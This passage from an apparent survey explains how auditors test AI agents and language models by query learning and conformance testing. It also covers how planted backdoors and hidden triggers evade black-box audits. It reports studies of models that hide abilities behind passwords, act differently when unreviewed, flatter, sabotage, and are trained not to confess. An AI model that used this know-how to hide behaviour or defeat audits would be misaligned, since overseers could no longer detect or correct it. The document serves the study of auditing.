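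To find out why runs failed, Menaged and colleagues took the answers each agent had collected and gave them to three standard programs that infer automata from fixed records. If any program found the right automaton, the agent had collected enough information but drawn the wrong conclusion. If none did, the agent had presumably asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways, and poor questions were the main problem for the weaker ones. The agents also wasted more queries as a run went on, by repeating a sequence or submitting a hypothesis that an earlier answer had refuted. After about 60 steps, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, wasted about a fifth of its queries.

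These agents worked under restrictions that an auditor could lift. They could not run code, and the setup kept their queries and answers but discarded their reasoning after each step. An agent that can write and run programs could run L* instead. The experiment therefore measures how well the models chose queries unaided, which an audit does not need to depend on.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, studied a task with counterexamples but no membership queries. A language model had to work out a hidden regular expression, a formula that describes a regular language, from strings labelled as inside or outside the language. After each wrong attempt, a program compared it with the target and returned strings on which the two differed. In the fullest version, the model also reflected on its previous error, and a repair loop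 sent back any attempt that contradicted the examples so far. The table gives success rates for the expressions with the most deeply nested repetition, which were the hardest in each of two collections.

| What the model received | Simple expressions | Extended expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

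These figures are for the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. With its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 reached 85.7% on the hardest simple expressions, so weak results from one model or setting are poor evidence of what a stronger one can do. The repair loop matters for audits because it prevents the model from submitting a hypothesis that the record already refutes, one of the mistakes that Menaged and colleagues observed. Without the loop, success on simple expressions of medium difficulty fell from 85.7% to 66.7%. The check is mechanical and requires no queries to the system.

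The success of these agents is consistent with Angluin's result about equivalence queries, which concerns hostile teachers and targets of growing size. The targets here had at most nine states, and the teacher was unusually helpful. It returned several counterexamples at once and grouped similar ones into patterns, such as one that stood for ten strings differing in a single digit. When Liu and colleagues replaced the patterns with individual strings, success at the same medium difficulty fell from 85.7% to 47.6%. An auditor who finds one failure can get some of the same benefit by testing close variants to see how far it extends.

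Training can improve a model's questions, at least on the task it trains on. *ECHO* (2026) describes an agent that received credit for how much each question narrowed the possibilities and learned to split the remaining candidates roughly in half, as in a binary search. But in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), the skill models learned on one family of puzzles did not transfer to the two others. An auditor faces a new system each time, so transfer matters more than performance on a familiar puzzle.

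In more recent work, a language model supplies hypotheses and an algorithm chooses the questions. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses this approach to discover the laws of simulated worlds. Its method passed 74.9% and 78.4% of cases at two budgets, against 15.8% for an earlier method based on language models. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses the approach to recover hidden programs from their outputs. The language model proposes candidate programs and gives each a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any queries. An algorithm groups the candidates that agree on a sample of inputs, picks the input whose output should narrow down the groups most, and discards every program that predicted a different output. It stops when one group holds more than half of the remaining probability. Compared with an agent that relied on the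 language model alone, this method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points and used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

The number of queries needed here depends on how plausible the truth seemed at the start. If the correct group has prior probability *p* and every answer carries at least γ bits of information, the number of queries is at most (1/γ) log₂(1/(2*p*)), rounded down, plus one. If the prior is one in a thousand and each answer carries at least half a bit, the maximum is 18 queries.

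The stopping rule is unsuitable for auditing without changes. Suppose the language model assigns 90% probability to the intended approval policy and 1% to the version that gives in at the third request. The algorithm would then stop before its first query and report the intended policy. Chan and Cotterell prove that it returns a wrong answer exactly when some group with a higher prior than the truth fits every answer received, and hidden flaws tend to start with a low prior. Raising the threshold from half to 99.9% would force a test that separates the two policies, provided the sample of inputs contains one. No threshold would help with a flaw that the language model never proposes.

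## What can stand in for the equivalence query?

L* exposed the flaw in the approval agent only after a teacher had returned the counterexample *rrr*. An auditor without such a teacher needs another way to look for counterexamples and to decide when to stop looking. The three main substitutes are trying random inputs, working through a list of tests derived from the hypothesis, and comparing the hypothesis with what happens inside the system. Any of them can produce a counterexample, but they justify very different conclusions when none turns up.

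### Random testing

Angluin described the simplest substitute in 1988. The auditor draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution, sends each one to the system and compares the system's output with the hypothesis's output. The first input on which they differ serves as the counterexample. If the outputs match on every test, the auditor accepts the hypothesis.

The number of tests depends on how much error the auditor will tolerate. Suppose the hypothesis is wrong with probability greater than ε on an input drawn from the distribution. One random test misses the error with probability below 1 − ε, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^*n*, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). To keep this probability below a chosen level δ, (1/ε) ln(1/δ) tests are enough. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 300 tests.

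But L* proposes several hypotheses, and each check is another chance to accept a bad one. With 300 tests per hypothesis, the risk over three hypotheses could reach 15%. Angluin's rule therefore makes each check stricter than the last. The *i*-th hypothesis has to pass

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

tests, which reduces the chance of wrongly accepting it to δ/2^*i*. The sum δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … never exceeds δ, however many hypotheses L* proposes. The auditor has to draw a new sample each time, because L* may have built the latest hypothesis to fit the earlier ones.

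The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a standard Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. With probability at least 1 − δ, the auditor's final hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the distribution.

For the three hypotheses of the approval example, the rule gives 369, 439 and 508 tests, while L* needed only 27 membership queries to build them. Wrong hypotheses usually fail much sooner. If the auditor draws uniformly from the 63 sequences with at most five messages, 17 of them contradict the first hypothesis, so finding a counterexample takes about four tests on average. Two contradict the intended policy, so finding one takes about 32. Only the correct hypothesis has to pass all 508 tests, so most of the tests check a model that is already right.

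Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra tests. With ε at 1%, reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% adds about 390 tests per hypothesis, while reducing ε to 0.1% multiplies the number of tests by ten.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the auditor sampled. If the auditor samples uniformly from the 63 short sequences, the chance that 439 tests all miss the approval agent's flaw is less than one in a million. If the auditor instead samples from records of ordinary use, where one conversation in 10,000 exposes the flaw, 439 tests would find it only about 4% of the time. The auditor would probably accept the intended policy, and the guarantee would still be true, since that policy matches the agent's behavior in 99.99% of ordinary conversations. But the guarantee would not cover a customer whose software automatically repeats every refused request, because that customer's conversations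 follow a different distribution.

A sampling method can also leave out a whole kind of input. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, examined a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that had apparently learned to recognise balanced brackets. An existing extraction method, which records every unbalanced sequence as rejected without querying the network, used random testing in place of equivalence queries and returned exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced brackets. When da Silva and Yovine also sent unbalanced sequences to the transformer, it accepted 9,535 of 12,001. An auditor who tests an agent only with well-formed requests could similarly miss how it handles malformed ones.

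Each of those 9,535 acceptances proves that the transformer had not learned the grammar. If there had been none, da Silva and Yovine still could not have turned the 12,001 tests into a PAC guarantee, because the learner chose the tests while building its model instead of sampling them at random. For the same reason, an auditor can't count the 27 queries that L* chose towards the 508.

### Conformance testing

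Conformance testing, a branch of software testing, checks whether a black-box system behaves as a specification requires. An auditor can use the hypothesis as the specification. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe the classic recipe, known as the W-method. The auditor first chooses a number *k*, the most states that the system could have beyond those in the hypothesis. Every test then has three parts:

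1. a sequence that reaches one of the hypothesis's states;
2. any sequence of up to *k* + 1 further messages;
3. one of the continuations that distinguish the hypothesis's states from each other.

The auditor runs every combination. If the system has at most *k* extra states and passes every test, it agrees with the hypothesis on all inputs, however long. The separating continuations show that the system has at least as many states as the hypothesis. From those states, the auditor tries every sequence of up to *k* + 1 messages. Each increase in length reaches at least one new state until none are left, so sequences of up to *k* messages are enough to reach all the extra states. One more message tests the transitions out of them.

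In the approval example, the sequences ε, *a* and *ar* reach the three states of the intended policy, and the continuations ε and *r* distinguish them. With *k* = 0, the W-method produces eleven different tests, the same queries L* had already made. An auditor who assumes the agent has no extra states would therefore accept the intended policy without learning anything new. With *k* = 1, the method adds twelve tests, including *rrr*, which consists of two requests in the middle and the continuation *r*, so the auditor finds the flaw without a teacher. Checking the correct four-state model with *k* = 1 takes 39 tests, 23 of which L* had already made.

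The number of tests rises steeply with *k*, because the number of middle sequences grows roughly as |Σ|^(*k* + 1), where |Σ| is the number of message types. The table gives the number of middle sequences for each state of the hypothesis.

| Extra states allowed (*k*) | 2 message types | 50 message types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 51 |
| 1 | 7 | 2,551 |
| 2 | 15 | 127,551 |
| 3 | 31 | 6,377,551 |

Sequences of exactly four messages account for 6.25 million of the last figure, nearly all of it. For a hypothesis with three states and two separating continuations, the total is about 38 million tests, which would take more than a year at one test per second. Allowing for three extra states is reasonable, because if the approval agent gave in at the fifth request instead of the third, it would have six states, three more than the intended policy.

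Better test design can't remove this growth. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the middle part of the test is unavoidable, and the number of extra states measures the tester's uncertainty about the black box. The size of the hypothesis matters less, since the worst-case total length given in *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) is on the order of |Σ|^(*k* + 1)*n*³, where *n* is the number of states in the hypothesis.

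An auditor must also assume something about the system, because any finite list of tests leaves longer sequences untried. But Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, doubt that anyone can justify a small *k* for a black box, since each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states.

Their main result makes the assumption easier to defend. They prove that W-method tests also work for any system whose states all lie within *k* messages of the states that the auditor's access sequences reach. Such a system can have far more than *k* extra states. For a learned model of a computer's network software with 55 states and 13 inputs, the tests for *k* = 2 cover systems with up to 57 states and some with as many as 9,309. The auditor therefore has to judge how many messages it could take to reach a hidden state from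 those already reached, which is often easier than guessing how many hidden states there are. A small *k* is enough for a state reached by three requests in a row, but not for one that requires a password spread over ten messages.

Some alternatives to the W-method that use fewer tests lack this property. Vaandrager and Melse give an example in which a method called SPYH produces five tests for a two-state turnstile. The tests detect any faulty turnstile with up to three states, but a faulty one with five states passes them all, even though each extra state is only one step from a known state. An auditor who chooses a smaller test suite should check which assumption its guarantee depends on.

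The amount of work testing takes also affects the choice of learner. Kearns and Vazirani's tree-based algorithm uses fewer membership queries than L*, but Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) point out that it needs *n* rounds of learning for an automaton with *n* states, while L* finishes in fewer rounds and depends less on testing. Each round requires another search for a counterexample. If those searches take a lot of work, the original L* may take less work overall, despite its larger table.

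### Looking inside the system

An auditor with access to a neural network's internals can use them to decide which inputs to try. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) did this for recurrent networks, which were then central to language processing. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its state vector, a list of numbers, after each one. Its possible states therefore form a continuous space, but L* needs a finite number of states.

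Weiss and colleagues divided this space into regions and treated each region as one state of a second automaton. To find where a transition leads, they took one state vector from the region, fed the network the next symbol and noted which region the new vector fell into. They then explored this automaton and the L* hypothesis in parallel. Wherever the two automata conflicted, the researchers ran the network on the sequences involved. If the network's output differed from the hypothesis's, they gave L* a counterexample. Otherwise the division into regions was too coarse, so they split a region and restarted the comparison.

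The internal comparison directed the search to sequences that random testing would rarely produce. In one experiment, two networks had learned to recognise balanced brackets mixed with ordinary letters, and were 100% accurate on some 44,600 training examples. Few random strings of letters and brackets are balanced, so a crude hypothesis that rejects nearly everything matches the network on almost all of them. Given 400 seconds for each extraction, random testing produced automata that handled brackets nested to depths of two and three, while the internal comparison produced automata that both reached depth eight. It also found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

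A network for recognising simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on its 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The internal comparison quickly showed that it accepted "25.net" as an address, while random testing found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. Although the "25.net" error showed that the network did not follow the intended rule, Weiss and colleagues never obtained a good description of the rule it did follow. The last automaton that L* proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance.

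Agreement between the two automata does not prove that either one matches the network, because the automaton built from regions is only an approximation. In one experiment, the process accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. The counterexamples are always genuine, though, because the process checks each one against the network.

Transformers do not pass a state vector from one symbol to the next, so later researchers needed a substitute. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and applied the method to the imitation. The extracted automata agreed completely with the transformer on many simple languages, but agreement was only 69% to 76% on four of the five languages that the transformer had failed to learn. An auditor who searches an imitation should test any apparent counterexample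 on the real system, because the fault may exist only in the imitation.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, argue that the imitation is unnecessary. They used the transformer's own activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the output layer as the state after each sequence. They recovered the target machine in 17 of 18 runs across six simple languages that their one-layer transformers could learn. One of these languages tracks a walker's moves along a row of three squares. The method returned the correct machine for this language in all three runs, but on sequences of 100 moves the transformers disagreed with that machine about 5% of the time over the last ten positions. The comparison ended before reaching sequences long enough to show the difference, so an auditor relying on it would have reported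 that the model followed its specification.

These networks were tiny, and what query learning has recovered from full language models is a separate matter. Looking inside a network also requires access that outside auditors often lack. Methods that don't look inside can also improve on random testing. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues treated the networks as black boxes and used conformance tests guided by the current hypothesis.

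### How much does a test suite for agents cover?

Developers commonly test AI agents with benchmarks, which are fixed lists of cases. A pass supports the hypothesis that the agent is safe, but the list rarely comes with a stated distribution or a bound on hidden states. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what three benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list plausible sequences of tool calls and then write realistic, non-malicious user requests based on them. In one case, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different email.

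To decide whether a failure was new, Chen and colleagues turned the benchmark's own cases into short safety rules, enough to stop every unsafe action the benchmark had revealed. They added these rules to the agent's instructions and counted how many of the new cases still led to unsafe actions. Their headline figure is more than 20% of new cases across 12 environments, such as email and travel booking. The share ranged from 5.6% to 78% in tests with three inexpensive models and 500 cases per environment. In a further test on five environments, it was 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B.

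These percentages describe the generated cases, and nobody knows how often such cases arise in ordinary use. They also depend on how the cases are generated. For a health agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 69.6% of SafeAudit's cases remained unsafe, compared with 20.2% of those from a language model given only a description of the agent and a request for unsafe cases. Both tests used the same rules and number of cases. A weak model may also fail because it doesn't follow the added rules, even when they cover the situation. The model that judged the actions is 91.5% accurate, so its mistakes could account for much of the lowest percentages.

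As the number of generated cases grew, the share of uncovered failures rose and then levelled off. This plateau could mean that the search was nearly complete or that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases. Chen and colleagues do not claim absolute completeness. Their strongest evidence is the individual failures, because each one is a specific case that the benchmark's rules did not prevent.

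### Stating the result

Suppose the auditor of the approval agent has reached the correct four-state model and cannot find a counterexample. The claims the auditor can make in the report depend on how they searched for one.

After random testing, the report could say that the model predicted the outcome of all 508 conversations in a fresh sample, and that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that is wrong on more than 1% of such conversations. The report has to describe where the conversations came from, because the percentages are meaningless without that. It should not say that the model is 95% likely to be correct, because the 5% is the failure rate of the procedure, and even a successful run can accept a model that is wrong on up to 1% of such conversations.

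The W-method supports a stronger but conditional claim. With *k* = 1, the auditor can report that the model is exactly right if the agent has at most five states, or if every state is within one message of those the model already contains. No test result can confirm this condition, so the auditor should give reasons for it, perhaps from the agent's design documents. A reader who thinks the agent might keep a longer count of refusals then knows which assumption to dispute and how many more queries a larger *k* would require.

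A comparison with the system's internals shows only that the search found no disagreement before it ended. The report should give the time limit and the longest sequences examined, without a confidence level. For a benchmark, it should list the cases the agent passed and state who or what wrote them and how the auditor judged the results.

These qualifications do not apply to a counterexample. If the agent deletes a file after three unapproved requests, the intended policy does not accurately describe the agent, regardless of which method found the conversation.

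## Can questioning alone rule out a rare hidden behaviour?

Some behaviours appear only under an unusual condition, or trigger, so an auditor can run many tests without finding a counterexample. In the worst case, the trigger is so well hidden that the auditor has to try nearly every possible input. The triggers that researchers plant in language models usually leave more clues, but audits still miss many of them.

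### One string among 2ⁿ

Angluin worked out the worst case in 1988. Suppose a system shows the behaviour on exactly one of the 2^*n* strings of *n* binary digits, and the auditor knows this but not which string it is. The auditor may ask membership queries, and equivalence queries in which each hypothesis names a single string. Finding the right string can take 2^*n* − 1 queries.

In the proof, an adversary answers the queries without having chosen a secret string. The adversary keeps a list of candidates, which at first contains all 2^*n* strings. If the auditor asks whether the behaviour occurs on a string *x*, the adversary says no and crosses *x* off the list. If the auditor proposes that *x* is the secret string, the adversary also says no, crosses *x* off and returns *x* as the counterexample, because the hypothesis predicts the behaviour there and the system doesn't show it. Every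 string still on the list fits all the answers so far, so the auditor can't be sure of the secret while two or more remain. Each query removes at most one string, so reducing the list to one takes at least 2^*n* − 1 queries.

A real system can't move its trigger like this, but that doesn't help the auditor. As long as every answer is no, the auditor's method fixes which string comes next, so the trigger may be the last string tested. Testing the strings in random order keeps a fixed trigger from always coming last, but an auditor who makes *m* different membership queries still finds it with a probability of only *m*/2^*n*. If the system may have no trigger, the auditor has to test all 2^*n* strings to rule one out.

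Suppose the approval agent deletes every file when it receives a message consisting of a secret four-word phrase. If the words come from a list of 2,048, there are 2^44 possible phrases, about 17.6 trillion. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take more than 550 years.

The behaviour is simple to learn once a teacher supplies counterexamples. A machine that accepts only one string of 44 binary digits needs 46 states, and L# would learn it in fewer than 7,000 queries if the counterexamples had at most 64 digits. The only difficulty is finding the first counterexample. Angluin's equivalence queries don't provide it because each hypothesis has to name one string. If the auditor could submit the hypothesis "the behaviour never occurs", the only possible counterexample would be the secret string. Angluin notes that a single superset query, which asks whether a proposed set contains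 every input with the behaviour, would also reveal it. In an audit, an incident report may happen to reveal the same string.

### Rare in testing, common in use

A trigger that nobody ever uses does no harm. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies triggers that are rare in tests and common afterwards. The trigger has probability at most ε on a test input and at least δ on an input in use. (In the previous section, δ was a failure probability.) The difference can be unintentional, as in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car that developers test on few snowy roads and then sell to someone who lives where it always snows. The definition would also cover a model that recognises tests.

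If the auditor draws test inputs at random, the random-testing rule from the previous section applies. The auditor needs about ln(20)/ε tests for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, or 2,996 tests when ε is 0.001. At the same ε, a 99% chance requires 4,606 tests.

With far fewer tests, the auditor can't estimate the risk in use. In the earlier example, one test conversation in 10,000 exposed the approval agent's flaw. Suppose one conversation in ten exposes it for the customer whose software repeats refused requests. A run of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If it does, the record looks the same as it would for a safe agent, so the auditor has to report the same risk for both. The true risks are 0 and 10%, so the errors in the two cases average at least five percentage points. Allowing for the runs that do find the flaw, the average error is still at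 least 4.5 points.

Srivastava proves a general bound of this kind. With *m* random tests, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

where *L* is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives 2.3 points in the example, half the figure from the direct argument, because Srivastava's proof uses a looser inequality. But the theorem only covers an auditor who keeps sampling from the test distribution. The car's auditor could simply go and find some snow.

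A second theorem covers an auditor who chooses each input in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava assigns every input a random number between 0 and 1 and makes it a trigger if the number is below ε. The answers to earlier queries carry no information about the next input's number, so even the cleverest choice hits a trigger with probability ε, and *m* queries find one with probability at most *m*ε. The expected error in the worst case is at least

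(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

This bound guarantees only a small error, because the triggers are scattered at random. On average they make up the same share of inputs in use as in testing, so δ can't be much larger than ε. With ε at 0.001, *L* at 1 and 100 queries, the guaranteed error is about 0.02 percentage points. An auditor who ran no tests and declared every system safe would be wrong by only 0.1 points on average about these unsafe ones. An error of 0.1 points can still matter, since an agent that handles a million conversations a day would fail in about a thousand of them. But the theorem doesn't show that an auditor who chooses questions well can overlook a behaviour that is common in use, and it doesn't cover triggers that follow a pattern the auditor could exploit.

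To get a large gap, Srivastava gives somebody in the deployment environment a secret that the auditor lacks. The secret is the key to a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each input consists of a request *x* and a code π, and the trigger is present when applying the function to π gives *x*. A random pair almost never matches. Whoever holds the key can reverse the function to find a matching code for any request, so every input in deployment can contain the trigger while no efficient auditor can find an input that does.

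The result depends on the unproven assumption that such functions exist. The auditor must also be unable to compute the function in the forward direction, or they could pick any code, compute the matching request and submit the pair. By Angluin's counting argument, a shared secret phrase would also hide the behaviour from an auditor with a limited number of queries, without any cryptography, but a single leaked conversation would reveal the phrase. With the trapdoor, a leaked pair reveals the code for only one request.

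Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box evaluator, who applies a probe to the model's internals to detect whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is its rate of correct detections plus its rate of correct rejections, minus 1. To estimate the risk in use to within ε_R, with failure probability η, it is enough to collect

(18/(γ²ε_R²)) ln(12/η)

samples from testing and the same number from use. For a probe with γ = 0.8, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 62,000 of each.

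But the black-box evaluators in the other theorems get no inputs sampled from actual use. If they did, they could run the system on them and average the harm. By the inequality Srivastava uses, 738 samples would give the same accuracy and confidence without a probe. The comparison doesn't show how much seeing the internals helps, because realistic inputs may account for most of the advantage.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

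Cryptography can hide a trigger even from an auditor who knows how the check works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

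Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can query both the original classifier and the altered one can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Even after seeing examples of altered applications, the auditor can't produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the backdoor can survive the usual updates, so the bank can't count on further training to remove it.

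An auditor who reads the code might still notice that it checks signatures. A second construction removes that clue for two specific kinds of model, a random-features model and a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company trains the model honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one, even with all its parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues do not extend this stronger result to the large networks behind today's language models.

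These theorems rule out a universal test for backdoors, but they assume a malicious developer with some skill in cryptography. They aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident. Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to protect against a backdoor without detecting it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company trained the model correctly, or it could add random noise to each application to disrupt the signature. Adding noise works only if the bank knows roughly how large the hidden changes are, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

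### Triggers that leave clues

An auditor has no clues to help find Srivastava's scattered triggers, because they don't resemble one another, a small change to one usually stops it from working, and the system behaves normally on all other inputs. Triggers that a language model learns from training examples tend to be less well hidden.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a fixed hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Part of the trigger was often enough to produce the sentence. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An auditor could therefore find this trigger by queries alone, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives only 100,000 single tokens to try, compared with 10^25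 five-token sequences. Other models were harder to set off with fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear relation to size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

The models also leaked their training data. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the models only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the models often wrote out whole training examples, including the trigger. The team's scanner collects 510 such outputs and looks for recurring fragments. It then tests which fragments make the model's output more predictable and disturb its attention, the mechanism that relates parts of a text to each other. This last step needs the model files, so a customer with ordinary access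 can't run the whole scanner.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. On a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the six models.

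Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears when the user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have triggered the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals, already knowing the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. However, many different messages satisfy a trigger based on meaning, so an auditor who guesses the right topic may find it with a few ordinary questions.

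The auditor may be able to establish that something is hidden without finding the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five pairs of models with 8 billion parameters each. One model in each pair had learned a bad behaviour, such as not mentioning obvious risks, and showed it only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. The other never learned the behaviour. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 responses per model for each, revealed no difference between the two. An auditor who happened to say that nobody would review the responses would presumably have seen the difference at once.

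Kane and colleagues then trained both models on 450 open examples of the habit, updating only a small, randomly chosen share of the parameters. In every pair, the model that already had the habit picked it up more readily. They also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes pretends to have run code. An earlier team had found this behaviour only through a large search over prompts. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training them all. It produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found in the model.

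The method requires the auditor to suspect the particular behaviour, or something close to it. A negative result is also weak evidence. One of the five models had a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished, and it failed to pick up even that habit when the team trained 5% of the parameters. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Comparing parameters before and after training can also reveal a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) finds that detecting a backdoor this way is easier than identifying its trigger. The original test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusual learning rate. Correcting for the size of the parameter changes removed these false alarms. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained a model could easily flag a clean one for the same reason.

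### How often do audits find planted behaviours?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied opening texts for the target to continue.

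Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. For models trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger auditing agent could probably do better. But the figures include behaviours that appear in many ordinary responses, so they may overstate the chances of finding a rare trigger. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

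In one planted behaviour, the target model gave only positive feedback to users who said they were researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary conversation. With a tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. The target kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies. As with the leaked training examples, the auditor got the trigger from the model instead of guessing it.

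Audits do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of two harmless models. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test with models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and found black-box methods largely ineffective. The more promising methods, such as further training on relevant tasks, needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

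### How much access should an auditor have?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than queries. They want auditors to be able to inspect a model's parameters and internal activity, train it further, and see its training data, documentation and internal test results. Like Angluin, they point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Developers who know the tests can also correct the tested cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues worry that today's black-box audits will become the accepted standard simply because they came first.

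In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should receive. The same data and training procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence of what the public will use. Queries also work for any type of model, protect trade secrets and let an auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes insufficient, but they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Both papers therefore accept that some audits need more than queries, and they differ mainly over how much more a regulator should routinely demand.

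Black-box results are, at best, faithful to a system's behaviour on the inputs tested, and only if the system doesn't treat a test differently from ordinary use. Cen and Alur write that these results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong a claim for hidden triggers.

Their framework is more useful for deciding when queries are enough. They treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system meets a requirement. Some requirements concern averages, such as the rates at which a hiring tool selects men and women, and an auditor can estimate these by running the tool on a representative sample of applicants. Others concern the worst case, such as never deleting a file without approval. For worst-case requirements, as in conformance testing, passing every test proves compliance only under an assumption about where failures could occur.

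The audit's outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system complies, an auditor who finds no trigger has to pass it, and the developer has little reason to disclose more. Under the opposite presumption, the developer has to supply the missing evidence, perhaps by opening the model and its training records to inspection.

Deeper access doesn't guarantee success. In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, although some of those needed control over the raw prompt, which ordinary customers may not have. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction would defeat even an auditor who had the parameters and all the training data. But most clues that have exposed planted triggers without a lucky guess came from access beyond ordinary conversation.

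Developers can give such access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the parameters. Some companies already sell access to interfaces for further training. Kane and colleagues think developers could adapt these so that an outside auditor could run their test without seeing the parameters.

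## What have query-learning methods recovered from language models?

The recurrent networks that Weiss and colleagues studied only accepted or rejected sequences. Language models write text, so researchers must decide what counts as a yes before they can use membership queries. They have used the pronoun a model chooses and the strings it can write, and some ask for its numerical scores instead of a yes or no. All of these studies targeted something much narrower than open conversation.

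### Rules about gender and occupation

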